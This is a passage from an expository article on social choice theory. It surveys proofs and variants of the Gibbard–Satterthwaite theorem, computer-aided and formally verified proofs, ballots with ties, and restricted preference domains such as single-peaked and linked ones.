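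This step needs three voters, so it cannot take us from one voter to two, and the two-voter case always requires its own proof.

### Satterthwaite's induction

Satterthwaite's original proof also adds voters one at a time, but it starts from a single voter and three alternatives. In Eichinger's account, the aim is to show that every strategyproof rule for three alternatives either is dictatorial with all three in its range or has an alternative that can never win. This is easy for one voter, because she gets her favourite alternative in the range.

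For the next step, Satterthwaite represents a rule for n + 1 voters as a table. The last voter has six possible ballots, and fixing any one of them leaves a rule for the other n:

| Ballot of voter n + 1 | a b c | a c b | b a c | b c a | c a b | c b a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the other n voters | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |

The first n voters can change the result only within a column, so the large rule is immune to manipulation by any of them if and only if all six small rules are strategyproof. The remaining step is to find the combinations of small rules in which voter n + 1 cannot gain by switching columns.

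By the induction hypothesis, each small rule belongs to one of seven classes, one for each possible range, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations of classes. Satterthwaite divides these up step by step and discards whole groups at once. For example, suppose that when the first n voters all submit c b a, f₁ elects a and f₂ elects b. If voter n + 1's true ranking is a c b, submitting it elects b, her last choice, while submitting a b c elects a, her first. Every combination in which the classes of f₁ and f₂ produce these outcomes is therefore manipulable, whatever the classes of the other four rules.

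Seventeen combinations survive, and every strategyproof rule among them is dictatorial or excludes an alternative. The number follows from the full list of strategyproof rules. In one combination the dictator is among the first n voters, and in another it is voter n + 1. Three combinations give constant rules. The other twelve consist of four for each of the three pairs of possible winners, because voter n + 1 may be able to guarantee both alternatives in the pair, only the first, only the second, or neither.

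Satterthwaite's article is 31 pages long and Barberà and Peleg's is eight, but the lengths are not quite comparable. Satterthwaite's article also contains the correspondence theorem, but it omits the induction on the number of alternatives and refers readers to the thesis for details of the eliminations. Eichinger asks whether there is a principled way to eliminate the cases, and option sets provide one. With two voters, the range of each column is voter 1's option set when voter 2 submits that column's ballot, so Satterthwaite's seven classes are the seven possible option sets. Barberà and Peleg's argument excludes the impossible patterns of option sets in three short steps.

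### Letting a computer do the smallest case

Checking a large but finite number of cases is a natural job for a computer. A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment of values makes it true. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, explain how to express a voting rule in this form. With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 profiles and 108 variables, each of which stands for a statement of the form "x wins at profile P". The formula combines these conditions:

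- At least one alternative wins at each profile (36 clauses).
- No two alternatives win at the same profile (108 clauses).
- If y wins when a voter is honest and she prefers x to y, then x does not win when she submits a false ballot (1,080 clauses, some of them repeated).
- Each alternative wins at one or more of the 36 profiles (3 clauses).
- For each voter, there is a profile at which her favourite loses (2 clauses).

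An assignment that satisfies every clause would describe a resolute, onto, strategyproof rule without a dictator. If the solver finds that none exists, the theorem holds for this case. The solver avoids examining all 3³⁶ rules one by one by tentatively choosing a winner at one profile, working out what this implies elsewhere, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction.

For larger elections, people still have to prove that a counterexample would produce a smaller one. Chatterjee and Sen (2014) note that Tang and Lin do this by conventional induction. Merging two voters gives an election with one fewer voter. To remove an alternative, Tang and Lin place it at the bottom of every ballot, where a unanimous, strongly monotonic rule can never elect it, and consider the resulting rule for the others.

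Suppose there are at least four alternatives and each of these smaller rules has a dictator. The dictator must be the same voter every time. If voter 1 dictated when d is at the bottom and voter 2 when e is, we could put d and e in the bottom two places on every ballot, with voter 1 ranking a first and voter 2 ranking b first. Then a would win with d last, and b would win with e last. But swapping d and e raises nothing above the winner, so the winner cannot change. This common dictator also dictates the full rule. If a won while she ranked b first, we could move some third alternative to the bottom of every ballot. This raises nothing above a, so a would still win, but b should win because she dictates the smaller rule.

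Tang and Lin published the complete argument for the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, using a search program for the smallest case. The program found exactly two unanimous, strongly monotonic rules for two voters and three alternatives, both dictatorships. Without unanimity it found 17, matching the count by hand. They used a SAT solver for the smallest case of Arrow's theorem, and it settled the resulting formula of 106,354 clauses in under a second. They report that the method also proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but leave that proof to another paper. The theorem already follows from their published result, because strategyproofness and strong monotonicity are equivalent.

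Endriss (2024), in *Automated Reasoning*, observes that Tang and Lin were mainly interested in the induction, but that automating the smallest case proved more influential. Later researchers have used this automation to find new theorems, including some about tied winners. For the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the computer saves little work, because the option-set proof of the two-voter case takes less than a page and covers any number of alternatives.

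A solver can also help people find a readable proof. Geist and Peters did this for the earlier result that, for three voters and three alternatives, no strategyproof rule always elects an alternative that a majority ranks first. Their formula has 12,048 clauses. A second program reduced it to nine clauses about five profiles. The nine clauses are still contradictory, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Geist and Peters then translated them into a short proof in English.

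Such a set need not be the smallest possible. The earlier proof, which starts from the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, needs only seven clauses about four profiles.

### What proof assistants have checked

A SAT solver handles one finite case at a time. With a *proof assistant*, a person writes a general proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step. Wiedijk (2009) reports in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* that Peter Gammie completed a proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle in April 2007. Nipkow's derivation of the theorem from Arrow's theorem also uses Isabelle.

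Nipkow's formal text, *The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, contains the onto form of the theorem for finitely many voters with strict rankings, but not the sharper version about the range. The number of alternatives may be infinite. Some rankings of infinitely many alternatives have no top, as when a voter always prefers the larger of two whole numbers, and a dictator with such a ranking has no favourite to elect. The theorem therefore implies that no onto, strategyproof rule exists when there are infinitely many alternatives.

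Nipkow found several gaps in the published proofs he formalized, although none affected the truth of a theorem. A textbook proof of Arrow's theorem by Noam Nisan left out a case. In deriving the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Nisan also called it "obvious" that whoever dictates the collective ranking dictates the winner. To prove this, Nipkow had to use strong monotonicity again. His derivation of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem was only 20% shorter than his direct proofs of Arrow's theorem, which casts some doubt on the common view that the first theorem follows easily from the second.

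The proof is still in Isabelle's public archive, and the development version of its documentation, Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, dates from April 2026. Other researchers have begun to formalize voting theory in Lean, a newer proof assistant. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) focuses on properties of particular voting methods, and Liang proves Arrow's theorem in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*.

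The two kinds of program can also work together. For a theorem about tied winners, *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) used Lean to verify that the formula given to the solver correctly expressed the problem. Readers then only had to trust that the formula had no solution, as several standard solvers had found.

### Recent proofs

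*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat 2018) gives a newer proof by hand, adapted from Amartya Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem. The proof starts with the whole electorate, which can impose any alternative by ranking it first, and shows that every group of two or more with this power contains a smaller group that also has it. Repeating this step eventually leaves one voter with this power.

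*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, by Yuliy Baryshnikov and Joseph Root, represents profiles and outcomes as geometric shapes. With three alternatives and one voter, consider the sets of rankings that place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Any two of these sets overlap, but no ranking belongs to all three. If we draw a point for each set and join the points whose sets overlap, we get the outline of a triangle, which is topologically a circle. The sets "not *a*", "not *b*" and "not *c*" form a circle of outcomes in the same way. For *n* voters, the shape built from profiles has *n* independent loops, one for each voter.

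A unanimous, strongly monotonic rule gives a continuous map from the shape for profiles to the circle for outcomes. Once we know which voters prefer a to b, one of the two cannot win, so the map sends all profiles with that pattern to either "not a" or "not b". For each voter, Baryshnikov and Root count how many times the outcome goes round its circle when we follow her loop once. They prove that the count is one if she is a dictator and zero if she is not. When all the voters go round their loops together, unanimity makes the count one. The individual counts add up to this total, so exactly one voter is a dictator. With m alternatives, spheres of dimension m − 2 replace the circles. The proof requires much more mathematics than the option-set argument, but it gives a geometric reason why voters cannot share the power to decide.

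Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, compares rules that fall short of the theorem's conditions, considering only those whose winner depends solely on the voters' first choices. Every unanimous, strategyproof rule has this property. Bonifacio calls a profile *dictatorial* if no voter whose favourite loses can change the winner by changing her ballot. A profile is *manipulable* if some voter could gain by lying there, or could if she ranked the alternatives below her favourite differently.

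Every profile is either dictatorial or manipulable, but not both. If a profile is not dictatorial, some voter whose favourite loses can change the winner from x to y. Suppose her true ranking has the same favourite but places y above x. Her first choice is unchanged, so x still wins when she votes honestly, and she gains by getting y elected instead. Conversely, a profile where someone could gain in this way is not dictatorial. One rule therefore has fewer manipulable profiles than another exactly when it has more dictatorial ones.

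Two-voter plurality, with three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, has 28 dictatorial profiles and eight manipulable ones. In those eight, one voter ranks b first and the other ranks c first. The winner is b, but the voter who prefers c can elect a instead by ranking a first. She prefers a to b at four of the eight.

A strategyproof rule has no manipulable profiles, so all its profiles are dictatorial. Bonifacio still has to prove that a single voter is the dictator at every profile. The proof starts with two voters and handles larger electorates by merging voters, an idea Bonifacio credits to Arunava Sen. This step takes most of the work, because a profile can be dictatorial even when no voter is a dictator. If a million people vote by plurality and one alternative leads by thousands of votes, nobody can change the result alone, so the profile counts as dictatorial even though no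 voter has any special power.

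## When voters may rank alternatives as equal

The proofs so far have assumed strict rankings, but voters are often indifferent between some alternatives or know too little about them to rank one above the other. This section allows ties on ballots, with (a b) c denoting the ballot that ranks a and b equal and c below them. Three alternatives can then be ranked in 13 ways instead of six: the six strict rankings, three with a tie at the top, three with a tie at the bottom, and one that ranks everything equal. Five voters can submit 371,293 profiles instead of 7,776. The rule must still name exactly one winner (a later section allows several). As before, it is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a winner she strictly prefers by submitting a false ballot.

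### There is still a dictator

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem survives with a slightly weaker conclusion:

If each voter may submit any ranking, with or without ties, then every resolute, strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners has a dictator. Here a dictator is a voter whose favourites among the possible winners always include the winner.

The proof needs a substitute for strong monotonicity. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, use a condition that they take from Barberà and Peleg:

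> Suppose x wins and one voter changes her ballot. If she now ranks x strictly above every other possible winner that she previously ranked below or equal to x, then x still wins.

Every strategyproof rule satisfies this condition. Suppose instead that the winner changed from x to z when the voter changed her ballot. If her old ballot ranked z above x, she gains by submitting the new ballot when the old one is honest. Otherwise, her new ballot ranks x strictly above z, so she gains by submitting the old ballot when the new one is honest.

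If an alternative x wins at some profile, it keeps winning as the voters change one at a time to strict ballots with x first. Every possible winner therefore also wins at some profile of strict ballots, and the theorem for strict rankings yields a dictator, say voter 1, for all such profiles. Now suppose that x wins at a profile with ties, although voter 1 prefers another possible winner, y. If she changes to a strict ballot with y first and x second, and everyone else changes to strict ballots with x first, then x still wins by the condition. But the ballots are now all strict and voter 1 ranks y first, so y should win, which is a contradiction.

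### Breaking the dictator's ties

When ballots are strict, the dictator and the range completely determine the rule. But if the dictator ranks a and b equally, above c, either a or b may win, so the rule also needs a way to choose between them.

One way to break a tie among voter 1's favourites is to use a fixed order, such as b before a before c. Another is a *serial dictatorship*, in which voter 2 chooses among voter 1's tied favourites, voter 3 chooses among any that voter 2 also ranks equal, and so on. If a tie remains after the last voter, alphabetical order decides the winner. A serial dictatorship is strategyproof because a voter's ballot doesn't affect which alternatives she chooses from, and she always gets one of her favourites among them. Later voters choose only among alternatives that she likes equally.

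A third method, applying the Borda count to the dictator's tied favourites, is not strategyproof. Suppose that voter 1 ranks a, b and c equal and the other five vote as in the first section's Borda example, where three rank them a b c and two rank them b c a. As before, b wins, but one of the three can elect a by submitting a c b. Voter 1 is still a dictator, since she always gets one of her favourites, so a dictatorial rule need not be strategyproof when voters may rank alternatives as equal.

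Under any strategyproof method, each ballot the dictator might cast leaves the other voters with a smaller strategyproof rule whose possible winners are all among her favourites. Conversely, any method built this way is strategyproof, because the dictator never has a reason to lie. A smaller rule with three or more possible winners must have a dictator of its own. One with two can be a majority vote, and one with a single possible winner is constant.

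The second dictator need not always be the same person. For example, if voter 1 ranks a, b and c equal at the top, voter 2 might decide among them, but if voter 1 ranks a, b and d equal at the top, voter 3 might decide. A majority vote might settle a tie between only two alternatives. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, characterise the strategyproof rules as combinations of sequential dictatorship and a form of committee voting.

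Additional conditions can eliminate all rules except serial dictatorships. In *On Societies Choosing Social Outcomes, and their Memberships*, Bergantiños, Massó and Neme (2017) study a society that chooses both an outcome and which of its members will stay. Anyone who leaves is indifferent about what the remaining members do, so ties are unavoidable. They prove that serial dictatorships are the only rules that are strategyproof, unanimous and "outsider independent".

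### Alternatives that cannot win

When voters submit strict rankings, the winner under a strategyproof rule doesn't depend on where they rank alternatives that can never win. This can change when voters may rank alternatives as equal. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2022) gives an example in which only a and b can win. The winner is b if voter 1 prefers b to a, or if she ranks them equal and puts c above both. Otherwise a wins. The rule is strategyproof because voter 1 always gets whichever of the two she prefers and nobody else has any influence. Yet if she ranks a and b equal and moves c from above them to below them, the winner changes from b to a.

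This allows many more strategyproof rules. With one voter and three alternatives, only one strategyproof rule for strict ballots has exactly a and b as its possible winners. With ties there are eight, because the voter can rank a and b as equal in three ways (with c above them, below them or level with them) and the rule can elect either a or b in each case.

Basile and colleagues see a practical use for such rules. A community may be able to build only one of two schools, but asking citizens to rank every possible project would let their wider preferences influence the choice. The benefit seems small, because the rankings of other projects can affect the result only through voters who are indifferent between the two schools.

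### Strong monotonicity leaves only constant rules

To apply strong monotonicity to ballots with ties, we have to decide whether an alternative tied with the winner counts as below it. Maskin and Sjostrom, like Klaus and Bochet, use the usual definition, which counts it. So L(x, Q) contains every alternative that is no better than x in Q, including x itself and anything tied with it. As before, if x wins and the ballots change without any alternative leaving this set for any voter, x still wins.

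For strict rankings this is the same condition as before. With ties, it has a drastic consequence. Let E be the profile at which every voter ranks all the alternatives equal. For every alternative x, L(x, Eᵢ) is the whole set of alternatives. So if x wins at any profile P, strong monotonicity implies that x also wins at E. But E has only one winner, so the same alternative must win at every profile. *A resolute, strongly monotonic rule on the domain of all rankings with ties is constant.*

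The argument also works without complete indifference. Maskin and Sjostrom take two alternatives that win at different profiles and consider a profile where everyone ranks both equal first. Strong monotonicity then requires each of the two to win. They credit the result to Saijo, whose article *On constant Maskin monotonic social choice functions* (1987) proves it for all rules that satisfy "dual dominance". Every rule on the unrestricted domain with ties satisfies this condition, but some rules for dividing goods through markets do not, so they can be strongly monotonic without being constant.

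Since any rule that a game can implement in Nash equilibrium must be strongly monotonic, the only resolute rules that remain implementable are constant. Even a dictatorship is no longer implementable. On strict rankings, a designer could implement it by letting the dictator name the winner. But if a and b tie for first in her ranking, naming either one is an equilibrium, so the game has two equilibrium outcomes while the rule prescribes only one.

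Strong monotonicity still implies strategyproofness, but trivially, since only constant rules are strongly monotonic here and constant rules are always strategyproof. The other direction of the Muller–Satterthwaite equivalence fails, because a strategyproof rule need not be strongly monotonic. Suppose voter 1 is a dictator, with her ties broken in favor of the first alternative in the order b, a, c. This rule is strategyproof, but if she changes her ballot from a b c to (a b) c, the winner changes from a to b, although nothing has risen above a. The proof for strict rankings relies on the voter preferring one of the two winners to the other. If her true ranking is (a b) c, she is indifferent between them, so she gains nothing by submitting a b c instead.

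Even a few ties can prevent strategyproofness from implying strong monotonicity. In an example from Klaus and Bochet, one voter decides which of two sites on a street will get a public facility. Her preferences are single-peaked, so she has a unique favourite spot, but she may like the two sites equally if they are on opposite sides of it. When she does, the rule chooses the first site if her favourite spot is a rational number and the second if it is irrational. She never gains by lying, so the rule is strategyproof, but it is not strongly monotonic.

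The condition from Barberà and Peleg avoids these problems because it applies only when the winner moves strictly above everything it was tied with. It implies strategyproofness on the full domain with ties, as the following argument about groups shows, although Le Breton and Zaporozhets caution that it does not do so in general.

### Two kinds of group manipulation

The earlier proof about groups also works with this condition. Suppose a group whose members all strictly prefer b to a could change the winner from a to b by voting falsely. Suppose each member instead ranks b first and a second, with everything else strictly below, as before. The condition implies that a still wins if the members switch to these ballots from their honest ones, and that b still wins if they switch from their false ones. The same ballots would then have two different winners, which is impossible.

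The condition therefore rules out manipulation by individuals and by groups whose members all gain. Since every strategyproof rule satisfies the condition, it is equivalent to both individual and group strategyproofness. On strict rankings, strong monotonicity was equivalent to both in the same way. Le Breton and Zaporozhets prove that individual and group strategyproofness are equivalent on any domain with enough rankings of the kind this argument uses.

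The equivalence fails if a group may include members who neither gain nor lose. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator and ties are broken in the order b, a, c. Voter 1 is indifferent between a and b and submits (a b) c, so b is elected. If voter 2 prefers a to b, voter 1 can help voter 2 by submitting a b c instead, which elects a and leaves her no worse off. This is a successful group manipulation under the definition that Takamiya uses, but not under the one that requires every member to gain.

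Takamiya's definition is more demanding than Le Breton and Zaporozhets's, which requires every member to gain, although they describe theirs as the most demanding conceivable. Theirs is more demanding than definitions that disregard groups whose members would betray each other. The appropriate definition depends partly on whether voters can exchange favours. Le Breton and Zaporozhets exclude payments between voters, but if voter 2 could offer voter 1 even a small reward, both would gain from the misreport.

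A serial dictatorship prevents the manipulation in this example, because voter 2's preference already breaks the tie. With a third voter, however, manipulation is possible again. Suppose voter 1 submits (a b) c, voter 2 prefers a to b, and voter 3 prefers b to a. Whichever of a and b wins, either voter 2 or voter 3 would prefer the other, and voter 1 can elect it by ranking it alone at the top. The same argument applies to every strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners, because every such rule has a dictator. So with three or more voters, no such rule is group-strategyproof in Takamiya's sense.

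Rules with only two possible winners can do better, preventing manipulation by groups as well as by individuals. Suppose a motion passes unless at least one voter prefers the status quo. If the motion fails, some voter prefers the status quo, and her ballot alone blocks the motion. A group could pass it only with her help, which would make her worse off. If the motion passes, nobody prefers the status quo, so nobody would gain by blocking it.

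Voters can do each other favours even when the ballot forbids ties. A voter who likes a and b equally must rank one above the other, and under a strategyproof rule either order is a best reply to any ballots the others submit. An indifferent dictator can therefore choose the order that suits a friend without reversing any of her own strict preferences.

Takamiya shows that strong monotonicity and this stricter form of group-strategyproofness remain equivalent if each voter's ties are fixed in advance. Each voter has a given grouping of the alternatives, is indifferent within each group, and can rank the groups in any strict order. No two alternatives may be tied for every voter. For example, the director of a project team might rank all outcomes strictly while each of the other members cares only about one part of the work. The earlier argument that every strongly monotonic rule is constant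 does not apply here, because voters cannot add new ties to their ballots.

### Which results need strict rankings

The central conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that a strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners has a dictator, does not depend on strict rankings. Most of the related results do:

| Result for resolute rules on strict rankings | When any ballot may contain ties |
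|---|---|
| A strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners has a dictator | True, but the dictator's ballot may not determine the winner |
| Every dictatorial rule is strategyproof | False, because it depends on how the rule breaks the dictator's ties |
| A strategyproof rule ignores alternatives that cannot win | False |
| Strong monotonicity implies strategyproofness | True, but only constant rules are strongly monotonic |
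| Strategyproofness implies strong monotonicity | False |
| With at least three alternatives, a unanimous, strongly monotonic rule is dictatorial | True only because no such rule exists |
| Strategyproofness implies group-strategyproofness | True if every member must gain, false if some may merely not lose |

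## When some rankings cannot occur

The proofs so far change ballots freely, so they work only if voters can have the resulting rankings. Suppose a, b and c are low, middle and high tax rates, and nobody ranks the middle rate last. Then the ranking a c b cannot occur, so the seven-profile proof fails at its first profile, where everyone submits a c b.

The *domain* is the set of rankings that voters can have. A strategyproof rule stays strategyproof when the domain shrinks, because there are fewer true rankings and fewer lies to check. Other rules may also become strategyproof, and on some domains these include very good ones.

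### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point, her peak, and prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of it. She may rank two alternatives on opposite sides in either order. With m alternatives on a given line, 2ᵐ⁻¹ strict rankings are single-peaked, because the last place must go to one end of the line, the next-to-last place to one end of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left. For ten alternatives, that is 512 rankings out of 3,628,800.

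Suppose three voters with peaks at 2, 5 and 9 have to agree on a whole number from 0 to 10. The *median rule* elects the middle peak, 5. The voter whose peak is 9 would like a higher number, but if she reports any peak from 5 to 10, the median is still 5. If she reports 3, the median falls to 3, which is worse for her. Her option set is every number from 2 to 5, and 5 is the one nearest her peak. The voter whose peak is 2 can get any number from 5 to 9, and she likes 5 best of these. The voter whose peak is 5 already has her favourite. In general, a voter can move the median only by reporting a peak on the other side of it from her true peak, and this moves the median further from her true peak.

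Choosing the average of the reported peaks is not strategyproof. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 9, the average is 5⅓, and the voter whose peak is 9 can raise it to 5⅔ by reporting 10.

The median rule also depends on the restriction. If the voter whose favourite is 9 preferred 3 to 5, she would gain by reporting 3. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) allows voters any preferences with a unique favourite and studies how much a voter must know about the others to manipulate such rules without risk.

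In 1980, Hervé Moulin characterised the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states the theorem, a rule for n voters is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof if and only if it elects the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed points. These fixed points act like extra voters whose ballots never change, and are often called phantom voters. With three voters there are two of them:

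| Fixed points | Winner for peaks 2, 5 and 9 | What the rule elects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 5 | the middle peak |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | the lowest peak |
| 10 and 10 | 9 | the highest peak |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4, unless all peaks lie on the same side of it, in which case the nearest peak |

There are 66 ways to place two fixed points on the scale from 0 to 10, and each gives a different rule. On the unrestricted domain, no anonymous rule with three or more possible winners is strategyproof.

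Moulin's theorem also has a version without anonymity, which *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states for onto rules that depend only on the peaks. Each set S of voters gets a number β(S), which never rises when the set grows. On the scale from 0 to 10, it is 10 for the empty set and 0 for the whole electorate. If tⱼ is voter j's peak, the winner is

min over all sets S of max { β(S), the highest tⱼ among the voters in S }.

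Each set S can therefore keep the winner at or below its highest peak or β(S), whichever is larger. With three voters, the rule picks the median peak if β is 0 for sets of two or three voters and 10 for smaller sets. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 9, the voters at 2 and 5 can keep the winner at or below 5, and no other set can keep it lower. If β is 0 for every set that contains voter 1 and 10 for every other set, voter 1 is a dictator.

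### Profiles with a Condorcet winner

With an odd number of voters, the median peak is a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in a majority vote. Any higher number loses to it because a majority of voters have peaks at or below the median, and any lower number loses because a majority have peaks at or above it. In the five-voter example, the Condorcet winner is b, although plurality elects a.

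Electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as one exists both before and after any change of ballots. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers y. A majority that does not include her prefers x to y, so x still beats y whatever she submits. The argument also works for a group whose members all prefer y.

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, consider all profiles of strict rankings that have a Condorcet winner. They prove that majority rule is the only non-dictatorial, strategyproof rule on these profiles. The theorem requires that every alternative be able to win and that the number of voters be odd, as Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) state in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*.

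If the number of voters is even, a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least two votes. One voter can reduce this lead to a tie but cannot make a rival the Condorcet winner. A rule could elect b when a is the Condorcet winner, a when b is, and the Condorcet winner in all other cases. This rule is absurd but strategyproof, because no single voter can change the result. Brandt and colleagues handle even electorates by breaking majority ties with a fixed ranking and including every profile that then has a Condorcet winner.

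They also show that the set of profiles cannot be made much larger. Suppose the number of voters is odd and we add any profiles without a Condorcet winner. If the enlarged set is connected, the only onto, strategyproof rules that do not use chance are dictatorships. Connected means, roughly, that one can move between any two profiles in the set by swapping two adjacent candidates on one ballot at a time, without leaving the set.

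Dasgupta and Maskin restrict the rankings that voters can have, instead of the profiles. They assume strict preferences over finitely many candidates and an electorate so large that only shares of the vote matter, which makes exact ties negligible. They impose six conditions:

- Strategyproofness, for groups as well as individuals.
- The Pareto principle: a candidate cannot win if everyone prefers another one on the ballot.
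- Anonymity.
- Neutrality.
- Independence, in the sense explained earlier.
- Decisiveness: the rule produces a single winner at almost every profile.

Majority rule satisfies all six on a domain if and only if no three rankings in the domain form a Condorcet cycle among any three candidates. No other rule satisfies all six on any domain.

To prove the second claim, suppose that only x and y are running, and that y wins although 60% of voters prefer x. By anonymity and neutrality, x must then win when 60% prefer y. But a third of y's supporters, 20% of the electorate, could then make y win by pretending to prefer x, because the ballots would show 60% for x. With more candidates, suppose y wins although a majority prefers x. By independence, y must still win if all the others drop out, but the two-candidate case rules that out. The Pareto principle covers domains in which everyone ranks x and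 y the same way.

On a single-peaked domain, only the median rule in Moulin's large family satisfies these conditions. Electing the lowest peak, for example, is not neutral, because reversing the scale turns it into electing the highest peak.

All this assumes that voters cannot submit rankings from outside the domain. When the decision is a single number, the ballot can ensure this by asking only for a peak. In a presidential election, voters can submit any ranking, and a group might create a cycle by lying. Dasgupta and Maskin handle a cycle by picking a winner at random from the smallest set of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. They show that at least one member of the group would risk getting a winner she does not prefer, though this may not deter members who are willing to gamble.

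The assumption that a Condorcet winner exists is more restrictive for some electorates than for others. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a study by Russell Mindich that found a Condorcet winner in every one of more than 1,500 races for the Australian House of Representatives between 1993 and 2019. Voters cast these ballots under a manipulable rule, so some may not have ranked the candidates honestly.

### Small domains that still force a dictator

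Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (2003), in *Dictatorial domains*, showed that a dictator can be unavoidable even when only a few rankings can occur. Call two alternatives *connected* if some ranking in the domain has the first on top and the second next, and another has them the other way round. A domain is *linked* if we can list the alternatives so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. On a linked domain with three or more alternatives, every unanimous, strategyproof rule is dictatorial.

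A linked domain needs at least 2m − 3 connections, each requiring two rankings, so 4m − 6 rankings can be enough. For ten alternatives, 34 rankings can be enough, whereas the 512 single-peaked rankings allow the median rule. The single-peaked domain is not linked because only neighbours on the line are connected, so no third alternative can be connected to both of the first two. *Recognizing Linked Domain in Polynomial Time* (Yang, 2017) shows that a computer can efficiently check whether a domain is linked. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) extends the theorem to rankings with ties below the top two places, for a proof about dividing a budget.

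With three alternatives, a linked domain must contain all six rankings, and excluding even one of them makes a non-dictatorial rule possible. Suppose nobody can have the ranking a c b, so anyone who ranks a first ranks b second. Under one such rule, voter 1 gets her favourite unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. Voter 1 cannot gain by lying, because if voter 2 chooses b, voter 1 gets her second choice and no lie would get her a. The same rule works on any domain with the *unique seconds* property, meaning that some alternative is always followed by the same second choice when it is ranked first. The rule is hardly more democratic than a dictatorship, since voter 1 still decides nearly everything.

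With four alternatives, domains of the same size can have opposite effects:

| Alternatives on a line (single-peaked) | Alternatives on a circle |
|---|---|
| a b c d | a b c d |
| b a c d | a d c b |
| b c a d | b a d c |
| b c d a | b c d a |
| c b a d | c b a d |
| c b d a | c d a b |
| c d b a | d a b c |
| d c b a | d c b a |

On the circle, each voter starts with her favourite and ranks the alternatives in order around the circle, clockwise or counterclockwise. This domain shares four of its eight rankings with the line. The median rule works on the line, but Shin Sato proved in 2010 that the circle forces a dictator. The circular domain is not linked either, so linkage is not necessary for dictatorship, although it is sufficient.

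In *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025) give another sufficient condition for domains in which each alternative is first in some ranking. First, voters can get from any ranking to any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent alternatives without leaving the domain. Second, from any ranking, they can make any number of swaps below the favourite and then one swap that changes it, again within the domain, and reach at least two different new favourites this way. Single-peaked domains fail the second part because b is the only new favourite that voters can reach from a b c d.

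The condition holds if some voters have single-peaked preferences and others have *single-dipped* ones, meaning that they prefer alternatives further from a least favourite point. Each kind of preference allows non-dictatorial rules on its own, but a domain that contains both allows only dictatorial ones. This could matter when choosing where to put a bus depot, which some residents want nearby and others want far away.

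The circular domain fails the first part of the condition, since none of its rankings is one swap away from another. If voters could misreport only by swapping two neighbours in their ranking, every rule on that domain would be immune to manipulation. No known condition identifies exactly the domains that force a dictator, according to the October 2026 version of the paper by Panda and colleagues.

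The linked, circular and single-peaked domains limit each voter's ranking separately. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, instead exclude combinations of rankings, keeping only the profiles at which no alternative is unanimously preferred to another. With three voters and three alternatives, 102 of the 216 profiles remain. A committee ends up with such a profile if it first discards every option that all its members like less than some other option. With at least three voters, a strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners is still dictatorial on these profiles.

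This is not obvious, because all the earlier proofs they know of rely on the excluded profiles. The seven-profile proof, for example, uses the case where everyone ranks a first. The result fails with two voters, since only profiles with exactly opposite rankings remain. If one voter changes her ballot alone, the new profile is outside the domain, so every rule is strategyproof.

Adding profiles can remove the need for a dictator. Suppose there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters, and add to Campbell and Kelly's domain all profiles at which everyone ranks z first. Let z win at these new profiles, and let a majority vote between x and y decide at the old ones. At an old profile, a voter can make z win by changing her ranking only if everyone else already ranks z first. She must then rank z last, because no alternative is unanimously preferred to another at the old profiles. The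 rule is therefore strategyproof, every alternative can win, and there is no dictator. On the old profiles alone, only x and y can win, so the theorem does not apply to the rule there.

### Continuous preferences

When the alternatives are points in space or ways of dividing money, it is natural to assume that preferences are *continuous*, meaning that if a voter prefers b to a, she also ranks every point close enough to b above a. This excludes many of the rankings used earlier. For instance, she cannot rank b first, a second and everything else below them, because she must also rank the points near b above a.

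Barberà and Peleg proved in 1990 that if voters can have any continuous preferences but no others, every strategyproof rule with at least three possible outcomes is still dictatorial. Lin Zhou then showed that the same is true if preferences must also be convex, as long as the possible outcomes do not all lie on one line (recounted in Moreno 1994, *Strategy-Proof Mechanisms with Monotonic Preferences*). Convexity means, roughly, that a compromise between two outcomes is never worse than both.

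Le Breton and Zaporozhets illustrate the difference with a fixed budget for public goods. If a town divides its budget between schools and roads, each division is a point on a line segment. Strictly convex preferences are single-peaked on this segment, so choosing the median of the residents' preferred divisions is strategyproof. If the town adds parks, the possible divisions form a triangle, and every strategyproof rule that can choose any point in it is dictatorial.

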